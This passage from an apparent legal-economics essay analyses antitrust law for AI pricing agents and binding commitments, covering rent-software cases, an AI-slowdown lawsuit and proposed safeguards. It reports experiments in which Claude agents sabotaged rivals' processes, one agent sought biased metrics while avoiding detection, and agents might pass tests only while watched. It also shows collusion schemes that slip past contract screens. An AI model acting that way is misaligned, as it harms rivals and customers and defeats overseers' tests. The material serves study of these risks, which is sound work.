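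The renters' federal class action has also ended in settlements. In October 2026, a court approved payments of nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). State cases continue. A federal judge has ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and court orders, but that the private settlements bar claims on behalf of their residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The settled cases provide little guidance on what plaintiffs would have to prove at trial.

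Two lawsuits against Yardi, another supplier of rent software, show how much can depend on the evidence. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, Judge Robert Lasnik let the renters' case proceed in December 2024. Much like the Supreme Court in *Interstate Circuit*, he reasoned that Yardi's marketing could be an invitation to act together, which landlords could accept by signing up and supplying their data. A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024) reports that the judge was willing to treat such collusion as illegal per se, meaning without inquiry into its effects. In March 2026 the renters were opposing Yardi's request for a ruling without a trial, and the judge dismissed claims against landlords from other states because the court had no jurisdiction over them.

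In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a California state court ruled for Yardi and its co-defendants in October 2025 without a trial. Cross's *New Ruling Clarifies Algorithmic Price-Fixing Antitrust Risk* places the decision in a growing wave of cases about competitors that use the same pricing algorithm. The evidence in *Mach* showed that Yardi's software did not use one client's confidential data to recommend another's rents. The code of a commitment device could likewise clear a firm accused of using it to collude, or prove the case against the firm.

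### California and New York

California changed its antitrust law with Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026. The bill defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. It bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, though such a conspiracy was already illegal. It goes further by banning anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing another person to adopt the price it recommends.

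AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law, whether or not the case involves an algorithm. A complaint must plausibly allege a conspiracy, but it doesn't have to include facts tending to rule out that the firms acted independently. This could matter more than the new prohibitions, because customers rarely know how a firm's software works when they sue.

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rental housing. It applies to software that collects rents or lease terms from several landlords, analyzes them and recommends what to charge. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on these recommendations is treated as having entered an illegal agreement, even without proof that the landlords communicated. A supplier that knowingly or recklessly helps landlords avoid competing is also liable.

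Neither legislature wrote its law with commitment devices in mind. The table shows how the rules would probably apply:

| | A company supplies a price block to all five sellers | Two sellers' agents read each other's code directly |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | Covered | Probably covered if managers knew |
| California's ban on coercion | Possibly covered | Doubtful |
| New York's rent law | Covered if the sellers are landlords | Uncertain, and only for landlords |

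California's definition would apply only if the price block used competitor data. The block would have to check that the other four sellers are running it too, and a court might count this as using competitor data. The sellers could object that the block enforces a price instead of recommending one, and that nobody coerced them because they installed it voluntarily. The second objection would be weaker if the supplier took a bond from each seller and kept it when the seller charged less.

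Two agents that read each other's code may not be using a common algorithm, because each firm runs its own program. California's ban on coercion would also not cover the fast firm in Brown and MacKay's model, because that firm pressures its rival with an algorithm that only it uses.

A price block, which prevents a landlord from charging less, might not fit New York's description of software that recommends rents. But its supplier would be helping landlords avoid competing, which the law covers more generally. RealPage sued New York in November 2025, arguing that the law restricts its freedom to give advice. The supplier of a price block would have a weaker free-speech argument, because a block gives no advice.

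### Whose act, and whose intent

A company is responsible for its employees' antitrust violations even if they acted against its instructions, as a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Basic Construction* (1983). AI agents aren't employees, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, a price set by a firm's AI agent is the firm's own price.

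An agreement is harder to attribute to a firm when none of its people knew about it. Harrington argues that a company can't be party to a meeting of minds if neither its managers nor its software has understanding. To explain why software might lack it, Harrington cites a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese correctly by following a rulebook, but understands none of the answers. Similarly, two pricing programs could coordinate without understanding that they are restricting competition.

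Contract law doesn't require this kind of understanding. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The act doesn't decide what counts as an agreement under Section 1. But a firm that relies on its agent's contract to buy 1,000 parts would struggle to explain why the same agent can't agree on a price with a competitor. In civil cases, courts will probably attribute both agreements to the firm.

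In criminal antitrust cases, prosecutors must also prove intent. The Supreme Court held this in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a case about wallboard makers who had telephoned one another to check prices. It also held that a defendant's knowledge of the probable effects of its conduct could be enough to show intent. In price-fixing cases, lower courts generally require proof that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement.

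This requirement is easy to meet when people use software to carry out their own plan. In 2015 David Topkins, an executive who sold posters online, pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with other sellers and writing code to apply them. A manager who knowingly installs the five sellers' price block would be in a similar position. The requirement probably would not be met if a manager told an agent to maximize profit without knowing it would negotiate a price floor. Carelessness isn't enough for a conviction, but courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A manager who suspected that the agent was negotiating prices and switched off its logs to avoid finding out would therefore run a serious risk of conviction.

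### Whether the old rules are enough

Harrington illustrates a gap in the law with two online booksellers. Each adopts a learning algorithm that its manager doesn't understand, and the algorithms learn to keep prices high. Harrington argues that the managers haven't violated Section 1, because they acted independently and didn't foresee the result. Courts look for communication because they can't observe managers' strategies. But an investigator can examine or test the code that contains a program's strategy, so Harrington proposes banning certain pricing algorithms directly.

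The argument is convincing for the booksellers, but it depends on their algorithms seeing only ordinary market data, such as past prices and sales. Agents that exchange code or proofs have communicated, and firms don't need to communicate that way to compete. Managers also have more warning than they did in 2018, because several experiments have now shown AI agents keeping prices high. The gap Harrington identifies is therefore wider for tacit collusion than for binding commitments.

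Schrepel has nearly the opposite worry, that scholars have exaggerated algorithmic collusion. Schrepel calls it "old wine in new bottles" and argues that it raises only two problems, detecting it and deciding who is liable, which lawyers can solve. As evidence of the exaggeration, Schrepel reported that a search of a legal database for "algorithmic collusion" found no cases. Litigation over hotels and rents has since made that count out of date, but it has mostly supported Schrepel's view of the law, since judges have applied old rules about invitations and shared information to new software.

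Schrepel expects antitrust law to be mostly ineffective against collusion on blockchains, because the participants can be anonymous and nobody can change or stop the contract. But a court doesn't need to stop the contract. It can fine the five sellers and order them to stop using software that follows it, even if they forfeit their bonds by complying.

Recent experiments have made the tacit case look more urgent. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two agents running Google's Gemini choose how much of two products to make. When the instructions stressed efficiency, each agent took over one product within two rounds. When the instructions told the agents to dominate the market and undercut each other, they had only partly specialized by the fifth round. Jain and Kiran want American authorities to explain when similar prompts could make competitors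 liable. Their test lasted only ten rounds for each set of instructions, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen. But it illustrates a problem of proof, because an instruction to be efficient is almost no evidence of an agreement.

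## Which commitments between competitors the law allows

Competitors often make lawful agreements. Banks agree on how to send money to one another, and rival phone makers agree on the shape of a plug. So a court that finds an agreement must still decide whether the law forbids it. American and European courts decide this differently, but both try to distinguish firms that are producing something together from firms that have merely stopped competing.

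### Naked and ancillary restraints

In the 1890s six American makers of cast-iron pipe formed an association to divide up their customers. For many jobs the association fixed the price the customer would pay, then held a private auction among its members. The member who offered the others the largest bonus won the job, and the rest submitted higher bids to make the bidding look competitive. The pipe makers argued in court that their prices were reasonable and that they had only prevented ruinous competition.

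Judge William Howard Taft rejected this defense in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898). He held that a limit on competition can be lawful if it is ancillary, meaning that it supports a larger lawful arrangement and goes no further than that arrangement needs. For example, someone who sells a bakery may promise not to open another next door for a few years. Without that promise, the buyer would pay much less, since the old customers might follow the seller. The pipe makers' promises supported no larger venture, and lawyers call such restraints "naked".

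American courts now apply the per se rule to naked price fixing, bid rigging and market division. The plaintiff has to prove the agreement but not its effects, and the defendants can't argue that it did some good. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court set out in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
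2. The defendants show that it also has benefits for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved those benefits.

The rule a court applies often decides the case. The legal scholar Michael Carrier found in 2009 that courts had dismissed 97 percent of the previous decade's rule-of-reason cases at the first step.

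### A joint price for a joint product

Agreeing on a price isn't always naked price fixing. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the television network CBS objected to the blanket licenses sold by two organizations of composers and music publishers. For a single fee, a broadcaster could play any of the millions of songs in an organization's catalog. The copyright owners were therefore selling at a common price, and CBS argued that this was illegal per se.

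The Supreme Court disagreed. No single composer could offer immediate access to the whole catalog, and a station could hardly negotiate with every composer before each broadcast. The license was to some extent a new product, so it had to have a price. Composers also remained free to license their own songs separately. The Court sent the case back for review under the rule of reason, and the lower court upheld the licenses.

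Three years later, in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society*, the Court refused to extend this reasoning to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees for insured patients. The doctors still treated patients separately and sold nothing new, so the agreement was illegal per se even though it set a ceiling on prices.

The five sellers could try to rely on *Broadcast Music* by calling their price block a "verified pricing service". The label would not help them, because buyers would get the same product and pay 20 instead of 10. The sellers would have a better case if they combined their products into something none of them could supply alone, set one price for it, and each stayed free to sell its own product separately at any price.

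### The four European conditions

In the EU, a restrictive agreement can escape the ban in Article 101(1) if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It imposes only restrictions that are indispensable to the benefit.
4. It does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

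In Europe, firms have to prove that their agreement qualifies for an exemption. In principle, even an agreement with an anticompetitive object can qualify, so Europe has no exact equivalent of the per se rule, but price fixing among competitors almost never qualifies.

EU law also recognizes ancillary restraints but applies a strict test. In *MasterCard v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a restraint is ancillary only if the main operation would be impossible without it. Making the operation easier or more profitable isn't enough. If a restraint fails this test, the firms can still try to show that it meets the four conditions.

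### Who gains and who pays

The second European condition requires that consumers end up no worse off, which is more demanding than requiring total benefits to exceed total harm. Suppose the five sellers form a joint venture that cuts their unit cost from 10 to 4 but ends competition between them. Their most profitable price is then 17, which raises their combined profit from zero to 169. Buyers' surplus falls by 115.50, from 200 to 84.50, even though total surplus rises by 53.50. The sellers could afford to compensate buyers, but the agreement doesn't require them to.

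A test based only on the parties to a commitment has the same weakness in a worse form. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies people who let software agents play a game for them. The people may not know how the agents will play, but they can jointly change the agents' instructions. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the old instructions.

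Suppose two sellers supply the whole market from the earlier example at a price of 20, and their agents haggle over market shares. Each agent can insist on the larger share or accept the smaller one. If both insist, a price war drives the price down to cost. The sellers now instruct their agents to stop any price war at 12 instead of 10:

| | Sellers' profits before | Sellers' profits after | Buyers' surplus before | Buyers' surplus after |
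|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent insists | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither insists | 50 each | 50 each | 50 | 50 |
| Both insist | 0 each | 18 each | 200 | 162 |

A milder price war helps the sellers only if their agents keep choosing as if a price war still earned them nothing. In one equilibrium of the original game, each agent insists 40 percent of the time and earns 42 on average. If the agents took the milder price war into account, they would insist 62.5 percent of the time and average only 37.50. If they can commit to choosing as before, each seller's average rises to about 44.90.

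The sellers do no worse in any row of the table, so the change is a safe Pareto improvement, although buyers lose 38 whenever there is a price war. Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition leaves out the buyers, as does the theorem about program equilibrium. The same mathematics would apply if two delivery drones agreed to toss a coin instead of colliding, an agreement that harms nobody. Proving that a commitment is safe for everyone who signs it is therefore no evidence that it is lawful.

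### Five commitments between agents

The table shows how the legal tools and the economic test apply to five commitments that AI agents might make. No court has ruled on any of them in this form, so the verdicts are predictions.

| Commitment | Who gains | Who could lose | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrowed service contract | Customer and supplier | Usually nobody | Lawful |
| Rule for sharing scarce computing capacity | The firms sharing it and their customers | Firms that the rule excludes | Lawful if the capacity gets used and newcomers can join |
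| Truce between conflicting agents | The agents' owners | Customers, if the truce divides them up | Lawful if it stops sabotage, illegal if it ends competition |
| Joint buying group | Members and perhaps their customers | Suppliers | Lawful for small groups that really buy together |
| Price floor | Sellers | Buyers | Illegal |

The escrowed contract is the easiest to approve. When a family's payment to a travel agency sits in escrow until the visa arrives, the two sides are buyer and seller, so neither gives up competing with the other. Approval can be harder if the contract restricts what the buyer does later. For example, a manufacturer's agent might release goods to a shop only if the shop's agent commits to a minimum resale price. Since *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007), American federal courts have judged such clauses under the rule of reason, while EU law generally treats them as restrictions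 by object. Competing suppliers that adopted the same escrow program with the same price clause would have a larger problem, similar to the one raised by the discount cap in *Eturas*.

A capacity rule restricts competitors, but it may let them produce more. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They sent it automatic requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. If the agents had worked for competing firms, a binding limit on requests would probably have helped all of them and their customers.

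The details of the limit matter. Suppose five firms share a system that can run 100 jobs an hour. A rule that gives each firm 20 slots, and passes unused slots to the others, fills the system whenever there is enough work. A rule that caps each firm at 12 leaves 40 slots empty even when customers are waiting, so it is an output quota. Excluding newcomers is also risky. In 1912 the Supreme Court required a group of railroads that controlled the terminals and river crossings at St. Louis to admit other railroads on equal terms. The harder cases are rules that base each firm's share on past use, which protects the largest firms, and queues that show each firm how busy its competitors are. The owner of the computers could avoid most of these problems by setting the rule itself, without consulting the firms.

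Anthropic's agents also made truces. Three copies of the same Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. They locked one another out and wrote scripts to kill competing processes. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers gave up their assignments.

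If all three agents work for one company, competition law doesn't restrict their truce, because an agreement needs at least two independent firms. If they work for competitors, a promise not to sabotage one another is still lawful, since breaking into a rival's systems isn't competition that the law protects. The contest is more troubling, because if the agents had been competing for customers instead of control of a program, the losers' promise to withdraw would have given the winner the market. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court held that two companies offering bar-exam courses broke the law by agreeing that one would not compete in Georgia and the other would not compete elsewhere.

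A contest can also be biased even when everyone agrees to it. In one run, the agent writing in the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". Competitors that use a contest to decide whose technology becomes a shared standard would have to guard against measures chosen this way.

Of the five, buying groups are the least certain to be allowed. Small shops whose agents order together may get a discount because one large delivery costs the supplier less than twenty small ones. If the shops compete with one another, they will probably pass on some of the saving. But a group that buys most of a supplier's output can also push the price down by buying less, and then both the supplier and the final customers may lose. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission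 regards a joint buying arrangement as unlikely to be harmful if the members together have no more than 15 percent of the market where they buy and no more than 15 percent of the market where they sell.

The shops must also actually buy together. If they agree on what each will pay and then negotiate separately, they have formed a buyers' cartel, which American and European law treat much like a sellers' cartel. This distinction matters when agents use a commitment device. An agent's binding promise to buy 1,000 units through the group helps the group get a volume discount, but a promise never to pay more than 8 elsewhere does not. A group might still defend some temporary limits on outside purchases as necessary to guarantee the volume.

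The price floor fails every test because it creates no product, supports no larger venture, and costs buyers more than the sellers gain. It would be illegal per se in the United States and fail the first condition of Article 101(3), even if the agents could prove they had kept to it. The agreement has no plausible defense, though it may be difficult to prove that a firm is responsible for what its agent agreed to.

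### Agreements between AI developers

Promises to develop AI more carefully are harder to classify than any of these five. Hua and Belfield examine fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI developers under EU law and conclude that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious problems. Some of the fourteen are modest, such as sharing information or setting common standards, but two are much more ambitious. Under the Assist Clause, from OpenAI's charter, a company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. Under a Windfall Clause, a company promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

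A company that makes either promise on its own hasn't made an agreement with a competitor. But if all the leading developers exchanged Assist Clauses, they would be agreeing in advance that most of them would leave the race. Hua and Belfield accept that the clause could make a company shut down or fundamentally change its business. The fourth European condition would be especially difficult to meet, because such a pact could leave one developer without serious competition.

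Hua and Belfield also point out that AI companies compete on how responsible they are. Cooperation on safety can therefore restrict competition on safety. An agreement on exactly how much testing to do might prevent developers from doing more, whereas a common minimum standard leaves them free to exceed it.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

The argument moved to court in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and that commercial pressure made the risks worse. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the essay appeared on September 12 and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed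 with it.

On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They argue that subscribers pay partly for better future models, so slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They are suing on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. The suit is less than three months old, and no reported ruling has addressed its claims.

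*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, lobbying for regulation or asking for an exemption. They also don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the essay as an offer and the responses as acceptance. They add that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later confirmed that OpenAI's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then been under way for weeks.

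The companies' best defense may be that this does not amount to an agreement. Praising a proposal in public is different from promising to follow it, and the companies may have been working together on tests rather than on how fast to develop models. Competitors may also legally seek new laws together, as the Supreme Court held in a 1961 case between railroads and truckers. The plaintiffs could still cite Lehane's statement as evidence of contact, and a court might find the facts close enough to *Interstate Circuit*, which involved an open invitation to act together, to let the case continue.

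In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The companies could cite it as evidence that no developer can safely slow down alone, but the plaintiffs could use it to argue that slowing down makes business sense only if competitors do the same, which courts treat as a sign of conspiracy.

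The plaintiffs also have to prove that the agreement harmed them. They would need to show how quickly the models would have improved without it, and what the missing improvement was worth to a monthly subscriber. An order to end the agreement could be easier to win than damages, because it wouldn't require an exact figure for past losses.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei's essay anticipated the legal problem and asked the US government to mediate discussions between AI companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The plaintiffs now cite the request as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's answer as evidence that they went ahead anyway. Using the request this way seems unfair to a company that asks for legal clarity before acting,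 but Altman's answer could be awkward for OpenAI if the plaintiffs prove the rest of their case.

Officials in Washington were hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said on September 15 that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his reason: regulation could keep out new competitors while the exemption let the existing companies work together. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out supporting an exemption. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than a waiver for some conversations.

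Enforcers have not ruled out all cooperation. In September a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The EU's antitrust chief thought competition between AI companies reduces risk, and was more concerned with the need to regulate them.

Some critics of the exemption still accept talks between the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows AI companies to do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

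In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published anonymous answers from antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as the letters in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One preferred to regulate AI developers directly, and another suggested a standard-setting organization. A third warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without clear limits would be a slippery slope.

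Guidance from the Justice Department would not stop customers from suing, as *Buist* shows, because a letter from the department describes only what it plans to do. Congress has sometimes given companies more protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, members of a registered research venture face the rule of reason and ordinary damages instead of triple damages. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defense when they follow certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. The first law covers joint research better than a joint decision to do less research. The second requires the government's involvement, which Amodei's narrow waiver would not.

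### What the engineers and carmakers were not allowed to do

One of the Chamber's experts thought *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding would reward cheap and careless designs that could endanger the public.

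The Supreme Court held that this was no defense. Under the rule of reason, a court can ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is good, because Congress has already decided that it is. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

This reasoning is a serious problem for a general pact to slow AI development, because the argument that competition makes companies build too fast to be safe has the same form as the argument that competition makes engineers design too cheaply to be safe. The companies could answer that a failed bridge kills a limited number of people, while an uncontrolled AI system might kill far more. But the Court did not base its decision on how dangerous bad engineering was, so the size of the risk is more a reason for Congress to act than for a judge to make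 an exception.

The ruling threatens cooperation less when it helps customers choose. The Court left room for professional rules that promote competition, and in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) it took seriously the argument that patients find it hard to judge dentists' advertising. AI companies could similarly argue that few customers can assess a model's safety, so common tests and shared accident reports make competition work better. They would still need a fair procedure. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep out plastic conduit, supposedly for fire safety.

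European enforcers have punished competitors for holding back a technology. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded for more than five years over systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should be able to travel between refills, and shared sensitive information about how much fluid the cars would use. The Commission found that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology was available. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros, while Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

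Article 101 names agreements that "limit or control" technical development, and the Commission treated this one as restrictive by object, so its decision did not depend on higher car prices. The plaintiffs in *Buist* are suing under American law, but plaintiffs in a similar European case could use the decision to show that slower innovation is a harm in itself. The US Justice Department brought a comparable case against carmakers over pollution controls in 1969 and settled it without a trial.

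AI developers could point out that they would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back one that would have protected the public. That difference matters when weighing benefits under Article 101(3), but it may not take a slowdown outside Article 101(1). The Court of Justice allows some restrictions that are necessary for a legitimate public aim, such as proper conduct in a profession. However, in two sports cases in December 2023, it refused to apply that exception to agreements that restrict competition by object.

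The developers would then have to meet all four conditions. Avoiding a disaster would benefit their customers as well as everyone else, and the Commission's 2023 guidelines accept benefits to society if the people affected overlap substantially with the customers in the market. But the developers would have to show that the benefit was concrete and verifiable, that neither regulation nor a developer pausing on its own would achieve it, and that competition would continue. A pact among all the leading developers to improve their models more slowly would probably fail to show at least one of these things, while a short delay to test for a specific danger would have a better chance.

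The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardize the filler neck for AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop software together to control the dose. AI developers could similarly build a common test or agree on a format for reporting accidents without promising how fast they would release new models.

Under current law, the plaintiffs in *Buist* have the better argument about justification if they can prove an agreement to slow down, but the companies do if they only shared safety work and supported regulation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic alone, both of which the plaintiffs say they accept.

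### If the developers could verify their promises

The slowdown dispute is about promises between companies, made by their executives. No AI agent negotiated the alleged agreement, and no device enforces it. Such a device might be attested software in each data center that blocks training runs above a certain size until a model has passed an agreed test.

Like the five sellers' price block, such a device would be strong evidence of an agreement. It would make a harmful restriction worse, because no developer could secretly break it to offer customers a better model. It also would not overcome *Professional Engineers*, which concerned the purpose of a restriction, not whether the members obeyed it.

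Precise terms could still help the developers in other ways. They could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model had passed a test without revealing to competitors how the model worked or when it would go on sale. This would avoid some of the information sharing that troubled the Commission in the carmakers' case. A judge could also compare the restriction with its stated purpose. If a test for a dangerous ability takes two weeks and the software holds back every new model for six months, the developers would have to explain the additional five and a half months.

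## Safeguards that would let agents cooperate without fixing prices

Courts can tell a delivery contract from a price floor, but only after someone brings them a case. AI agents might make thousands of agreements a day that no person reads. Researchers have proposed safeguards that would act sooner, by restricting the agents, watching the market or rewarding agents that report collusion. A commitment device could also reject some contracts. Most of the evidence comes from agents that can't make binding commitments, so applying it to a binding price floor requires some inference.

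### Banning pricing algorithms by what they do

Harrington would make certain pricing algorithms illegal per se, whether or not competitors had agreed to use them. An authority could look for the forbidden properties in the code. Because the code of a deep-learning system reveals little about how it sets prices, the authority could also feed the algorithm market data and record its prices. For example, it could lower only a rival's price and see whether the algorithm retaliates. But an authority can test only a fraction of possible market conditions, and an algorithm that keeps learning may have changed since the period under suspicion.

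Ideally, the ban would cover every collusive algorithm and no competitive one. Harrington suggests judging a proposed ban by a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(banned | collusive) / P(banned | competitive)

A ban that covers 80 percent of collusive algorithms and 4 percent of competitive ones has a ratio of 20. A higher ratio isn't always better. A ban that covers 10 percent of collusive algorithms and 0.1 percent of competitive ones has a ratio of 100 but leaves 90 percent of collusive algorithms legal.

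Harrington wants researchers to find out by experiment which properties to forbid. They would run learning algorithms in simulated markets until some settled on collusive prices and others on competitive ones, then look for properties that appeared only in the collusive cases. They would ban those properties and rerun the simulation to check that the ban made high prices rarer without disrupting competition.

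One candidate for a ban is price matching by algorithms. Harrington knows of no theory in which competing firms copy each other's prices exactly. A competing firm might respond to a rival's 10 percent increase by raising its own price 5 percent, for example. Firms could still charge identical prices under such a ban, as long as their algorithms didn't copy each other's prices.

A ban of this kind should rarely obstruct useful cooperation, because estimating demand or adjusting to stock levels doesn't require influencing a rival. Its main weakness is that the list of what it bans will be incomplete. For example, Brown and MacKay's fast firm raises prices without matching its rival. The five sellers' price block doesn't react to rivals' prices, so it would need its own entry on the list.

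An authority could instead limit the data that pricing algorithms use. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this approach, finding that when sellers change prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on which information their algorithms use. But a shop whose software has no data on a rival's prices can't respond when the rival offers a discount.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

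*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, by Riemer and colleagues, proposes that AI agents pass a behavioral test before they make market decisions. The test would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train models to pass it. Each agent would face copies of itself as well as known colluders and competitors. To pass, it would have to price close to the competitive level, since low profits alone could result from bad pricing. Changing the agent's instructions or retraining it would void the certificate.

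Critics could object that courts already infer collusion from economic evidence, and that requiring certification is premature when monitoring and later enforcement might be enough. Riemer and colleagues reply that high prices often have lawful causes, and that later enforcement works only if an authority can detect violations. This reply is good for tacit collusion but weaker for binding commitments, because they leave evidence in their code.

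An agent might also recognize the test and behave well only while it lasts. Riemer and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognized a test. Deciding how much one certificate should cover is also difficult. A certificate for one product and one set of instructions would expire with every update, while a broader one would provide less assurance about any particular use.

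The largest gap in certifying commitment devices is that a program separate from the agent can block low prices. An agent that would charge 12 on its own could earn a certificate, and its owner could then install software that raises every price below 20. Certification would therefore have to cover everything between the agent's decision and the price the customer sees, including software that firms use for harmless purposes, such as rounding prices or applying taxes.

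### Warnings and instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a warning on two sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47. Sellers given profit-focused instructions charged 1.73 on average. Warning them that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average to 1.58, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs.

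Ordinary business instructions mattered more than the warning. When Garra used Fish and colleagues' other wording to tell the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, they charged 1.40 even without the warning. A firm could therefore undo much of a warning's effect with an innocent-looking sentence.

Riemer and colleagues got better results by adjusting a model's internal activity, but the adjustment had less effect when only some of the sellers' agents had it, and a firm could easily reverse it. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading agents' stated reasoning is also not enough on its own.

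Strict instructions can also discourage useful cooperation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, warns that agents facing harsh penalties for coordination may become too cautious to cooperate legitimately. Instructions to the agent also would not affect a price block its owner had already installed.

### Limits on what the device will enforce

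A commitment device is a natural place for a safeguard because every binding promise has to pass through it. Its designer could make it reject any contract that sets a minimum price. The five sellers would then look for another way to write the same agreement, and at least two exist.

The sellers could agree to sell no more than two units each per period. At a price of 20, buyers want ten units, so each seller sells its two and makes a profit of 20. A seller that cut its price to 19 would still sell only two units, and its profit would fall to 18. The contract contains no price and looks like a rule for sharing scarce capacity.

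They could also agree to pay 10 per unit sold into a "quality fund" and divide the fund equally. Each unit then costs a seller 10 to make and 10 in fees, so competition lowers the price only to 20. The sellers earn nothing on their sales, but the fund collects 100 and pays each of them 20. A seller that cut its price to 19 would sell 11 units at a loss of 1 each, receive 22 from the fund, and end up with 11 instead of 20.

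A list of forbidden words or clauses would miss both contracts. A better screen would ask about the contract's effects:

1. Do any of the parties sell to the same customers?
2. Do any of the terms depend on what a party charges or sells to people outside the contract?

If both answers are yes, the device would hold the contract until a person reviewed it. The supplier's promise to deliver 100 parts by Friday would pass immediately, while the price floor, the sales cap and the quality fund would all need review. A fair rule for sharing computing capacity would also need review if it limited how much each firm could sell. The sellers could try to avoid a yes to the first question by each signing a separate contract with the same software company, so the device would also have to compare contracts that share a party.

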